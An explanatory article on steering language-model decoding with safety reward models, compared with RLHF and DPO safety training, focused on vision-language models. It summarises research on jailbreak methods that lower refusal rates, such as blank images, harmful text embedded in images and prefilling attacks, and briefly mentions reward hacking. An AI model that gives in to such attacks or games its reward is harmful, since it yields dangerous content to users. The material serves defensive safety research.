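# Steering Language-Model Decoding with Safety Reward Models, and How It Compares with Safety Training

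## What is decoding-time safety steering, and what is it meant to fix?

Decoding-time safety steering is a method for making a language model's answers safer as the model produces them, without changing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. A second model scores how safe each possible continuation of the answer would be, and the software that chooses the next word favours continuations with higher scores. Safety training, the more common approach, changes the weights before the model reaches users. Interest in steering grew partly because safety training on text carries over poorly to multimodal models, which take images as well as text and answer in text.

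### Tokens and decoding

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a prompt and the text written so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Decoding is the procedure that turns these probabilities into text. It picks one token, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text, until the model produces a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole response is therefore a product of single steps. For a prompt x and a response of T tokens y₁ … y_T:

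P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

*Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding methods, reviews several ordinary ways to pick the next token. Greedy search always takes the most probable token, which tends to produce repetitive text. Sampling draws a token at random, usually from a shortened list. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. A temperature setting makes the draw more or less random. All of these methods use only the model's own probabilities, so if the model gives a harmful continuation a high probability, they will usually produce it.

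### Safety training

Pretraining teaches a model to imitate a large body of text, some of it harmful. Developers then adjust the model's weights so that it follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests, which is called training-time alignment. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives higher scores to the kind of response people chose. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. *InfAlign* (2024) describes RLHF as a widely adopted way to improve a reward such as safety or quality.

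A model that chases reward alone can drift into odd text that happens to score well. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original model, with a weight β:

average reward − β · KL(new model ‖ original model)

KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For distributions P and Q over the same tokens, it is the sum over all tokens t of P(t) · log[P(t)/Q(t)]. It is zero when the two are identical. If the original model (Q) splits its probability evenly between two tokens and the new one (P) gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.37 (with natural logarithms).

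Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of preference data but needs no separate reward model. It trains the language model to make the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one, with the original model as the reference point. After training with either method, the weights are fixed and every user gets the same ones.

However, users enter inputs that the training data did not cover, sometimes on purpose. A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model produce harmful content that it would otherwise refuse to give. The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of jailbreak attempts whose response a judge rates harmful. Rates from different papers are hard to compare directly because judges differ a good deal. In *Same Model, Different Weakness*, Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026) count any response that a human annotator rates above the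 lowest of five levels of harm, while many other groups use another language model as the judge. In *Immune*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) argue that safety training alone may not be enough against jailbreaks, and the case is strongest for models that accept images.

### What an image does to text-based safety

Many multimodal models are built from a finished language model. *ETA* (Ding, Li and Zhang, 2024) describes the common construction. A vision encoder turns the image into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its content. A connector projects those embeddings into the space the language model uses for its tokens. The language model then processes the image and text together and writes its answer token by token. Developers train the connector first, then fine-tune the language model on examples that combine images and text. Any safety training the language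 model had came earlier and used text.

Liu, Shang and colleagues, in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, measured how much of that safety remains. They used VLSafe, a set of 1,110 malicious written questions, each paired with a harmless picture that is not needed to answer it. They asked the questions with the picture, with a blank image, with a caption instead of the picture, and with neither image nor caption. Another language model judged the responses, and the table gives the percentage it judged unsafe.

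| Model | Original picture | Blank image | Caption only | Question only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 61.53 | 56.87 | 5.52 | 1.91 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 31.80 | 38.51 | 1.25 | 0.68 |
| ShareGPT4V | 57.09 | 52.36 | 5.32 | 4.13 |

The blank image increased unsafe responses nearly as much as the real one in two models and more in the third, so the picture's content is very unlikely to be the cause. The effect was smaller on a second set, which paired written jailbreaks with related photographs, presumably because the wording of the jailbreaks already caused some unsafe responses on its own. On that set, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe responses 21.52% of the time with the picture and 12.73% without it.

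Liu and colleagues traced the failure to the model's hidden states, the vectors it computes internally. When they plotted these states in two dimensions, inputs with and without an image formed separate clusters. They hypothesized that an image shifts the hidden state out of the region where safety training had taken effect. To test this, they ran each question once with no image and once with a meaningless one, took the difference between the two hidden states as an estimate of the shift, and used it to move the real input's hidden state back. The share of unsafe responses from LLaVA-1.5-7B fell from 61.53% to 3.15%, while scores on two tests of general ability dropped by about two points each.

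This experiment changed no weights, so the model must already have had the capacity to refuse. The correction edits internal representations and uses no safety score, so it is not steering in the sense used here. After fine-tuning on VLGuard, a safety dataset that includes images, the same model gave unsafe responses to only 0.23% or 2.03% of the questions, depending on the training recipe. The experiment therefore does not prove that training cannot close the gap.

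The underlying problem is often called the modality gap, the separation between image and text representations inside the model. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VLM-GUARD*, found that LLaVA's hidden states largely separate harmful from harmless questions when the input is text, but that adding a blank image blurs the distinction. Adding the blank image also raised the attack success rate on 100 harmful instructions from 15% to 34%. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) found that, among several open models, those with a larger gap were more likely to respond unsafely. The gap appeared during pretraining and persisted through fine-tuning.

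That is a correlation. In a more direct test, Ding and colleagues replaced each image embedding with the nearest text-token embedding, which cut the unsafe rate by a modest 7%. They also observed that fine-tuning on images weakens the language model's safety even when the input has no image, so distance between representations is probably only part of the cause. *Risk Awareness Injection* (2026) explains the failure somewhat differently, arguing from experiments on Qwen2-VL that image features act as noise and drown out the signs of risk in the text. In both accounts, the language model still has the relevant safety knowledge but fails to apply it.

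### Newer models

The blank-image failure seen in LLaVA-1.5, an older model, has largely disappeared in newer ones. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten newer open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. When the written request was itself harmful, adding a harmful or blank picture barely changed how often most of them refused. The clearest exception was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose refusal rate fell from 90.7% to 76.9% with a harmful picture.

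Commercial models show a similar pattern. Ford and colleagues tested four of them on 363 harmful scenarios, each with a text-only version and an image version. In English, attack success rates were 11.6% with text only and 10.9% with an image for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 17.7% and 18.6% for GPT-5. Pixtral Large was safer with images. But 211 of the 363 image versions paired harmful text with a harmless picture, which is the easy case for a model that learned safety from text.

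Models refuse harmful requests less reliably when a picture conveys the harm. Li and colleagues paired harmful pictures with a neutral request to list the steps of the activity shown. Refusal rates ranged from 10.4% for GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking to 93.4% for Qwen3.5-9B. When the image instead contained the harmful request as written words, the rates ranged from 61.7% to 100%. All ten models refused less often with the picture than with either the written words in the image or the same kind of request typed as a prompt. Some of this difference may arise because a picture conveys intent less clearly than a sentence does, but evidence from inside the models also suggests that they handle harmful images less reliably. About 88 neurons per model, under 0.01% of the total, accounted for much of the refusal of harmful text, but the team found no comparable small group for harmful images. This was true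 both of language models with an added vision encoder and of models that their developers describe as natively multimodal.

Even written instructions are less likely to trigger a refusal when they appear inside an image. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) moved whole harmful instructions into images without changing their meaning, and the attack success rate rose by an average of 11.6 percentage points over text alone across three models. *PHANTOM* (2026), a large collection of attacks on current models, likewise found that the most effective ones embed harmful text in images.

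Warning the model in writing does not reliably help either. Yousaf, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Safe in Its Own Words* by adding a short instruction before the prompt that told LLaVA-CoT the input was harmful and it should refuse. The attack success rate fell from 55.6% to 0% for harmful text, but only from 70.1% to 51.5% for harmful instructions in an image. The two results are not fully comparable because the text test ran without the model's multimodal reasoning mode.

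### The proposed answer

Decoding-time safety steering adds a check while a model generates its answer. The model being steered, called the base model, may already have had safety training. At each step, it proposes possible continuations with their probabilities. A safety reward model, trained to score how safe a full or partial response is, scores these continuations, and the decoder combines the scores with the probabilities to make safer continuations more likely. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives avoiding repeated weight updates as the main practical advantage. For multimodal models, another advantage is that a scorer may catch a harmful answer in the output text even when the request came in as an image.

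### From controlled text generation to multimodal safety

The technique was used to control the topic or tone of text before it was applied to safety in multimodal models. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) attached small classifiers to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, without changing its weights. At every step, signals from the classifier shifted the model's internal activations towards the desired attribute, while a KL penalty kept the output close to that of the original model. The method worked but was slow, taking about 3.1 seconds per token on the largest GPT-2.

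*GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) reduced that to about 0.1 seconds, compared with 0.06 for the unguided model. It trains a smaller language model to write in either of two modes, such as toxic and non-toxic. The decoder compares each candidate token's probability in the two modes to calculate how likely the text is to be non-toxic with that token added. It does this for the whole vocabulary at once and uses the results to reweight the large model's choices. On a scale from 1 (non-toxic) to 3 (toxic), human raters scored GPT-2's text at 1.45 without guidance and at 1.17 and 1.13 with two versions of the guide.

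A token that looks harmless can still lead to harmful text, so a decoder needs a score that predicts how the finished text will turn out. In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) trained a classifier on unfinished texts to predict whether the finished text would have the desired attribute, then multiplied the language model's next-token probabilities by the classifier's predictions. In one test, the model had to complete Shakespeare's couplets with a line that scanned, rhymed and ended a sentence. The guided model succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned version of the same model and 0% for the original.

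Two later papers connected this work to RLHF. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) showed that a scorer for unfinished text can be trained as a value function, which estimates the reward the finished response will receive. Training it this way gives an exact link to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. In *ARGS*, Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024) replaced RLHF's reinforcement learning step by using a reward signal to adjust token probabilities during decoding.

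Safety methods for multimodal models followed within the year. In September, *CoCA* (2024) showed that written safety principles made LLaVA safer on image inputs, and that amplifying their influence on the output lowered attack success further. ETA, which appeared in October, built a new answer when a check on the image and a text reward model both flagged a problem. It did this sentence by sentence, choosing the best of several candidates each time. *Immune* (2024), first posted on 27 November, used a safety reward model during decoding to defend multimodal models against jailbreaks.

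## How does a safety score change the next word?

A steering decoder makes the same trade-off as RLHF, but one token at a time. It favors tokens with higher safety scores while staying close to the base model's probabilities, which reflect fluency and knowledge that a safety score does not measure.

### The formula

Let p(t) be the base model's probability for the next token t, and V(t) the safety score of the text with t added. The aim is to find new probabilities q(t) that make this quantity as large as possible:

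λ · (average of V under q) − KL(q ‖ p)

The steering strength λ sets the weight of safety relative to staying close to p. The steering objective is the RLHF objective from the previous section divided by β, so λ = 1/β.

A little algebra gives the best q. Define a candidate answer, r(t) = p(t) · exp(λ · V(t)) / Z, where Z is the sum of p(t) · exp(λ · V(t)) over all tokens and makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Substituting r into the objective turns it into

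log Z − KL(q ‖ r)

Z does not depend on q. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the maximum comes at q = r. The steered probabilities are therefore

q(t) = p(t) · exp(λ · V(t)) / Z

The decoder multiplies each base probability by exp(λ × score) and rescales the results so they sum to 1. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* proves that this solution is unique.

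Suppose a user makes a harmful request and the base model can open its answer by complying, hedging or refusing. For simplicity, each opening counts as one token. V is the chance that the finished answer will be safe if the base model writes the rest.

| Opening | V | Base probability | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Hedge | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
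| Refuse | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.87 |
| *Average safety* | | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.85 |
| *KL divergence from base* | | 0 | 0.05 | 1.64 |

At λ = 1 the multipliers are exp(0.10) = 1.11, exp(0.20) = 1.22 and exp(0.95) = 2.59. The products are 0.77, 0.24 and 0.26, and dividing each by their sum, 1.28, gives the fourth column.

Only differences between scores matter, since adding the same amount to every V cancels out in the rescaling. The ratio of refusing to complying starts at 1 to 7. At λ = 5 the formula multiplies it by exp(5 × 0.85), about 70, which makes it 10 to 1. The multiplier is never zero, so complying is still possible, with a 9% chance here. Some methods instead ban every token that scores below a threshold.

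### Why each token needs a value

The same formula holds for whole responses. If a complete response replaces the token and its final safety score replaces V, the formula gives the exact solution of the RLHF objective, as *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) sets out. Nobody can compute this solution directly, because Z is a sum over all possible responses, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 responses of 100 tokens.

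A decoder also has to choose each token before the response can be scored, so it uses the value V, the expected safety of the finished response given the prompt and the text so far. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) scores a finished response 1 if it is safe and 0 if it is not, so V is the probability that the finished response will be safe. The value before a token is the average of the values after each possible next token, weighted by the base model's probabilities. In the example, V before the first token is 0.70 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.95, or about 0.21.

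Putting V into the formula solves a narrower problem than the RLHF one, because it gives the best choice of next token assuming the unsteered base model writes everything after it. The decoder actually steers the later tokens too. The exact solution for whole responses accounts for this, and the difference can be large. If every response scores 0 or 1, the exact solution multiplies each opening's probability by 1 − V + V · exp(λ), the average of exp(λ × final score) over its possible endings. At λ = 5 this gives 0.35 for complying, 0.20 for hedging and 0.45 for refusing, compared with 0.09, 0.04 and 0.87 from the token formula. The exact solution allows more compliant openings because it also suppresses their unsafe endings. Under it, 94% of the responses that open by complying end safely, as do 97% of all responses.

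Calculating exactly how a safety score should change the next word requires averaging over every possible ending of the response, and the number of endings grows exponentially with length. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, give this as the reason no practical decoder matches the RLHF solution token by token. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* combines a helpfulness reward and a safety cost in one score. It likewise treats its token-level version as a heuristic and applies the exact interpretation only to methods that score complete responses.

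### Decoding with a score

ARGS, the method of Khanov and colleagues, applies the formula to a short list of tokens, using an ordinary reward model for the score:

1. Run the base model and take the k most probable next tokens.
2. Append each one to the text so far, and run the reward model on each of the k results.
3. For each candidate, add λ times its reward to the base model's score for that token.
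4. Keep the candidate with the highest total and start again from the longer text.

If the base model's score is a log-probability, as in Rashid and colleagues' account of the method, adding λ times the reward is the same as multiplying the probability by exp(λ × reward). Unlike the formula, however, the last step takes the top candidate instead of drawing one at random. In the three-opening example, this version always complies when λ is below about 2.3 and always refuses when λ is above that. A second version of ARGS draws at random from the reweighted candidates. In Khanov and colleagues' tests, it produced more varied text but a slightly lower average reward, 6.56 against 6.87.

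Khanov and colleagues tested ARGS on a fine-tuned LLaMA-7B with prompts from HH-RLHF, a public set of conversations in which people marked the more helpful and harmless of two replies. With k = 10 and λ = 1.5, the average reward was 19.56% higher than with greedy search. Some gain was almost guaranteed, because the same reward model both steered the decoding and scored the results. GPT-4, a more independent judge, rated the steered response at least as good as the greedy one 64.33% of the time. Raising k to 40 made little difference. Raising λ increased the reward only up to a point, after which the reward began to fall, perhaps because the decoder was choosing tokens that scored well immediately but led to worse continuations.

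Controlled decoding replaces the ordinary reward model with a trained value function called a prefix scorer. The decoder runs the base model and the scorer once each per token. The scorer returns a value for every possible next token, and the decoder samples from the formula's exact reweighted probabilities.

The same scorer can also choose between longer pieces of text. In blockwise best-of-K, the base model writes K alternative blocks of M tokens each, the scorer estimates V for each, and the decoder keeps the best block and repeats. There is no λ, and a larger K steers the output more strongly. ETA's sentence-by-sentence selection works in much the same way. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) uses blocks because scoring every candidate at every token takes a lot of computation. Its method trains a separate value function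 for each goal, such as helpfulness and safety, and at each block gives more weight to the goals being met least well.

When a block is as long as the whole response, the method becomes best-of-N, which samples N complete responses and keeps the one with the highest score. It needs no estimate of V because it only scores finished text. In the example, the base model ends safely about 21% of the time. With a perfect scorer, best-of-N would fail only if all N responses were unsafe, which happens 10% of the time for N = 10.

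Best-of-N also stays close to the base model for the safety it gains. Beirami and colleagues proved that its KL divergence from the base model is at most log(N) − (N − 1)/N, a formula that earlier papers had used as an exact value. The true divergence can be far lower. With two equally likely outcomes, one good and one bad, it never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, however large N is. Best-of-N is also more precise than reweighting the first token, because it scores the finished answer instead of its opening. The bound for N = 10 is 1.40. In the three-opening example, best-of-10 reaches 90% safety within that bound, while reweighting only the first token at λ = 5 reaches 85% at a divergence of 1.64.

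That precision requires more computation. The table lists the number of model calls needed for a 100-token response, with ten candidates throughout and blocks of 20 tokens. A base-model call produces one token, and a scorer call scores one piece of text or, in controlled decoding, all possible next tokens at once.

| Method | Base-model calls | Scorer calls |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 100 | 0 |
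| ARGS, k = 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Controlled decoding, token by token | 100 | 100 |
| Blockwise best-of-10 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Best-of-10 | 1,000 | 10 |

A call to the reward model often takes much less computation than a call to the model it steers, because the reward model is often much smaller. Rashid and colleagues estimated that scoring ten candidates per token adds 4.3 times the base model's own computation when the base model is the small GPT2-large, but only 0.47 times when it is Llama-2-7B with the same kind of reward model. Best-of-10 adds nine times, whatever the base model. In Khanov and colleagues' timing test, ARGS took 1.9 times as long as greedy search.

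Waiting time matters as well as total computation. Best-of-10 can generate its ten responses in parallel, but the user sees nothing until all ten are finished. Blockwise selection can show each block as soon as the decoder has chosen it. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* found that blockwise selection reached the same reward as best-of-K with up to ten times fewer samples.

*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) compared several of these methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct under prefilling attacks, which supply the start of a compliant answer. The attack success rate was 54.0% without steering, 43.1% with ARGS and 34.3% with best-of-64. Refusals of harmless prompts also fell, from 6.0% without steering to 4.0% with ARGS and 0.4% with best-of-64, so the extra safety did not come from refusing everything. The comparison favours best-of-64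 because it generates 64 full responses for every one that ARGS generates. About a third of the attacks still succeeded against best-of-64, and selecting among responses does not help when the base model almost never produces a safe one.

### Where the value comes from

Every method except best-of-N depends on an estimate of V. The most direct way to get one is to train a model, called a prefix scorer, to predict it. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* describes two ways to do this. In the first, which follows FUDGE, the base model writes complete responses, a reward model scores each one, and the prefix scorer is trained to predict that score from every earlier point in the text. A single response's score is a noisy estimate of the average, but the errors cancel out over many responses.

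The other method, CD-Q, trains the scorer to match the final reward at the last token. At every earlier token, it trains the scorer to match its own estimate one token later, averaged over the base model's next-token probabilities. CD-Q can learn from responses that another model wrote, whereas FUDGE works best with the base model's own. But CD-Q needs the base model's probabilities during training.

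V describes how the base model would continue, so a scorer trained for one model should in principle be wrong for another. Rashid and colleagues count this against the approach, because a new base model would need new sample responses and a newly trained scorer. In the controlled-decoding experiments, however, a scorer trained for one base model also improved another model without further training. Different models probably continue the same openings similarly enough for an imperfectly matched scorer to be useful. It is less clear how well a scorer would transfer between two very different models.

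Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *Transfer Q*, point out that the value in controlled decoding assumes the unsteered base model will finish the response, when in fact the steered decoder will. A better model might write a good ending to an opening that the base model usually completes badly. Transfer Q* therefore estimates the value with a model already trained on preferences, using a method such as DPO. For each of the k most probable next tokens, this model writes a trial completion, a reward model scores the finished text, and that score replaces V in the formula.

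This lets the reward model score complete text, as it was built to do. If the aligned model was trained on a different reward from the one now guiding the decoder, such as general helpfulness instead of safety, the method weights each trial by how much more likely a model aligned with the target reward would be to write it. Chakraborty and colleagues call this indirect transfer. In their tests, it still achieved the highest average reward when the two rewards differed substantially, while using the trials without the weighting did poorly.

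When a suitable aligned model was available, GPT-4 rated Transfer Q*'s responses at least as good as those of controlled decoding on 65% to 67% of prompts across three set-ups. However, the code for controlled decoding was unavailable, so the comparison used an approximation without the trained scorer. Transfer Q* also takes a lot of computation if each trial runs to the end of the answer. For a 100-token response with ten candidates per token, the trials alone generate about 50,000 tokens. It is hardly an alternative to training, because its formula reweights the aligned model's probabilities, not those of the untrained original.

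A DPO-trained model can also supply a score without writing any trials. Rearranging the formula for whole responses gives the reward that would turn the original model into the trained one:

reward(response) = β · log[P_DPO(response) / P_original(response)] + a constant for each prompt

The logarithm turns the product of token probabilities into a sum, so the reward is the sum of a score for each token. A token's score is positive if DPO training made it more likely and negative if it became less likely. The decoder can compute these scores for the whole vocabulary by running the two models side by side.

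*Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) includes a method of this kind among its comparisons. For each possible next word, the method divides the DPO model's probability by the untuned model's, raises that ratio to the power of 4, and multiplies the result by the untuned model's probability. A power of 1 would reproduce the DPO model, so a power of 4 exaggerates the changes that DPO training made. The safety score can therefore only be as good as the preferences in the DPO training data.

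### Can a reward model judge half an answer?

The cheapest estimate of V is the one ARGS uses, an existing reward model applied to unfinished text. It may also be the worst. Reward models usually learn from pairs of complete responses with the Bradley–Terry loss, which for a preferred response A and a rejected response B is

−log σ(score(A) − score(B))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The loss falls as A's score rises above B's. It depends only on the scores of finished responses, and Rashid and colleagues proved that a model can minimise it while giving arbitrary scores to fragments. In their extreme case, a reward model gives 0 to every fragment and the correct score at the last token. The openings in the three-opening example would then all score 0, and their probabilities would stay at 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 however large λ was.

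The theorem allows a reward model's scores on fragments to be arbitrary. Real reward models do somewhat better, but many still score fragments poorly. In *From Outcomes to Processes*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) took pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, cut both to the same length, and checked whether reward models scored the start of the better response higher. The models did so for 57% of pairs cut to 5 tokens and 60% of pairs cut to 50 tokens, where guessing would give 50%.

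That test is somewhat unfair, because the better of two responses does not always begin better. Xie and colleagues had GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 compare the fragments in place of human judges, and the two models' choices also often disagreed with the final ranking. The reward models agreed with GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 on more than 65% of pairs. Some of the apparent error therefore comes from uncertainty about how the text will continue.

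*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) provides a cleaner test because it shows how much better a model can do with the same information. Nikulkov, at Meta, trained reward models of several sizes on the same preference data and had them pick the better of two responses after seeing only the first half of each. Ordinary reward models were right 48% to 60% of the time, compared with 84% to 94% on complete responses. Nikulkov then retrained them with two additional penalties, one pulling the score at every token towards the final score and the other pulling it towards the score one token later. These penalties closely resemble the FUDGE and CD-Q methods. Accuracy on half-responses rose to 88.9% for the largest model, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, with no loss on complete ones. The first half therefore contained information that ordinary training had not taught the model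 to use.

The improvement depended heavily on model size. For Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters, accuracy on half-responses rose only from 52.3% to 57.6%. The implicit reward from DPO-style training reached 75.3% on the same model and stayed between 74% and 80% across all the models. On complete responses, however, it was the less accurate method, at 78% to 84%. Steering runs the scorer at every token, which makes a small scorer attractive, so the weak result for small models is a practical problem.

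*Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) provides some evidence in favour of ordinary reward models. On 50 prompts from HH-RLHF, it found that the correlation between partial and final scores grew steadily as more blocks of text were added. This counts against the strongest form of the objection, that scores for fragments are meaningless. But it is weaker support for steering than it looks, because a longer fragment contains more of the final text, so some increase is inevitable. The correlation may also partly reflect differences between easy and hard prompts, whereas a decoder has to rank continuations of the same prompt.

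Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, argue that how reliably a reward model scores partial text depends on where the text is cut. Their method, CARDS, lets the base model write until it is very uncertain about the next token, which tends to happen where one unit of meaning ends and another begins. A reward model then scores the text, and the decoder either accepts the new segment or discards it and samples another. Low-scoring segments are more likely to be discarded. In tests with LLaMA-7B on HH-RLHF, scores at these boundaries matched the final scores much better than scores after a fixed number of tokens. CARDS also cut decoding time by about 70% compared with earlier methods, since it neither scores every token nor discards whole responses. Its weakness for safety is that the first segment of a harmful answer can be complete,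 polite and harmless in itself.

Other solutions change how the reward model is trained. Rashid and colleagues cut the preferred and rejected responses to the same length, kept the original label, and trained the reward model on these fragments. With enough data, the difference between two fragments' scores then reflects the probability that one will become the preferred response and the other the rejected one. On a summarisation task, this method raised the average reward from 1.57 with ARGS to 2.36, close to the 2.41 of a model trained with reinforcement learning. On HH-RLHF dialogue, which is closer to a safety task, the reward rose only from −0.97 to −0.88, well within the margin of error, while best-of-10 reached 0.17.

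Labelling fragments this way is crude, because a rejected response may have begun well. Xie and colleagues used a second reward model as a filter. It removes fragment pairs whose labels contradict its scores and gives more weight to pairs whose scores clearly differ. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct on HH-RLHF, the resulting scorer raised ARGS's average reward from 2.72 to 2.85 and also helped a blockwise search. It lowered the reward from 3.26 to 3.11 for best-of-16, which scores only finished responses, so a scorer trained for steering is not necessarily better at judging finished text.

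*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) proposes scoring a fragment by its best possible completion, rather than by the average one as V does. This makes sense if the decoder can reliably find the best completion. But it seems too generous for safety, because almost any opening, even a compliant one, can still end in a refusal.

*Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) estimated the quality of a fragment by sampling several completions and averaging their rewards, much as one would estimate V. The gap between preferred and rejected responses appeared very early, and later tokens added less and less to it. A steering decoder therefore has the most to gain from accurate scores in the opening words, where the scorer has the least text to judge. Larger scorers may detect the difference sooner. In Xie and colleagues' tests, a 13-billion-parameter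 reward model needed 15 tokens to reach 63% of its largest score gap between good and bad responses, while a much smaller one needed about 35.

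## Where does the safety score come from, and can it see the image?

The steering formula works with any number as V, so developers must choose a model to supply it. The main options are a reward or cost model trained on ranked responses, a guard classifier, a small probe on the base model's internal states, and a large general-purpose model acting as a judge. They differ in accuracy and in how much compute they need, and many take only text as input.

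### How scorers are built

A safety reward model usually starts as a language model. Developers replace the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number, then train the model on pairs of responses with the Bradley–Terry loss. *BeaverTails* (2023), which introduced a public dataset of questions and answers, trained two scorers this way from Alpaca-7B: a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. Each takes a question and its answer as input and outputs a score at the last token.

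Helpfulness and harmlessness need separate rankings because they often conflict. When a user asks for something dangerous, a detailed answer may be more helpful while a refusal may be less harmful, so a single ranking mixes two judgements. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), a later text dataset, also ranks responses separately for each goal. Models fine-tuned on its separate rankings were significantly more helpful and less harmful than models fine-tuned on a single ranking.

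The cost model also learns from labels that mark each answer as safe or unsafe. A ranking cannot supply this information, since both answers in a pair may be dangerous. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so it gives a score of zero no particular meaning. The cost model's loss therefore has an extra term that pushes the cost below zero for safe answers and above zero for unsafe ones. The steering formula works without a meaningful zero, but a decoder that rejects text below a threshold needs one.

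Guard classifiers label a prompt or an answer as safe or unsafe, often with a category of harm. A decoder can use the classifier's probability for the label "safe" as the safety score. Most guard classifiers are language models fine-tuned for content moderation. *ExpGuard* (2026) reports that Meta's first Llama Guard was a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, that the third version used Llama-3.1-8B, and that the ShieldGemma models range from 2 to 27 billion parameters. Llama Guard 4 accepts images as well as text. *SalamahBench* (2026) reports that Meta made it by pruning a model and training it on data from two earlier guards, one of them for images, with extra multilingual and multi-image examples.

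A probe is much smaller. It is typically a linear classifier on the base model's hidden states, so it needs no second language model.

The judge is the most flexible scorer and the slowest. Developers give a large model the prompt and the answer and ask it for a rating. The judge in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also receives the image and scores each response from 0 to 10. Its instructions are to give low scores to both helpful answers to risky requests and stock refusals of harmless ones. Running a large judge on every candidate at every token would take too long, so judges are more useful for labelling training data. For *ContraSafe-VL* (2026), a multimodal dataset of 53,101 queries, Qwen3.5-397B compared pairs of responses for harmlessness and helpfulness. The team then trained a reward model for each goal on these comparisons and used both to score all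 the candidate responses.

### What a text-only scorer misses

ARGS and controlled decoding both use scorers that read only text. Suppose a user uploads a photo of wild mushrooms and asks whether they are good fried. The answer "Yes, in butter" is harmless if the photo shows chanterelles and could kill the user if it shows death caps. A text-only scorer receives the same words in both cases, so it has to give them the same score. At best, that score is an average over the pictures that usually come with such text:

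V_text = sum over images of P(image | text) · V(image, text)

If one such photo in a hundred shows a deadly species, "Yes, in butter" scores 0.99, and a warning to have the mushrooms identified first scores 1.00. With λ = 5, steering multiplies the odds of the warning by only exp(5 × 0.01), or about 1.05. A scorer that could identify the death caps in the photo would give the two answers 0 and 1, and steering would multiply the odds by exp(5), or about 148.

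Text-only scoring is much more useful when the text is dangerous on its own, as in instructions for building a bomb, or when the answer describes the picture. For example, advice to fry death caps is recognisably dangerous without the photo.

### Checking the picture separately

ETA, the sentence-by-sentence method of Ding and colleagues, keeps a text-only reward model and adds a separate check on the picture. The check uses CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space, so that a picture lies close to words that describe it. ETA works as follows:

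1. CLIP measures how similar the picture is to a written list of unsafe categories. A similarity of 0.16 or more counts as unsafe.
2. The base model writes a complete answer, and ArmoRM, a text reward model with 8 billion parameters, scores it. A score of 0.06 or less counts as unsafe.
3. If either check finds no problem, the user gets this first answer.
4. If both find one, the base model starts again with the words "As an AI assistant," and writes five candidates for each sentence. The decoder keeps the candidate with the highest score.

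The score in the last step is the sum of ArmoRM's score for the answer so far and a weighted CLIP score for how well the new sentence matches the picture. The CLIP weight is zero for the first sentence and 1/i for each later sentence i. CLIP measures relevance, so during the search ETA's safety score still depends only on the text.

On SPA-VL Harm, a set of harmful questions about images, ETA reduced unsafe responses from LLaVA-1.5-7B from 46.04% to 16.98%. The opening words alone lowered the rate to 30.94%, and the search alone lowered it to 32.08%. Without the CLIP part of the score, the full method reached 16.60%, so matching sentences to the picture did not make responses safer. It slightly raised GPT-4's rating of the responses' helpfulness, from 8.38 to 8.50 out of 10.

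Ding and colleagues required both checks to agree because this best balanced safety and usefulness. However, a harmful answer passes whenever the picture looks harmless, and a photo of mushrooms is unlikely to resemble anything on a list of unsafe categories.

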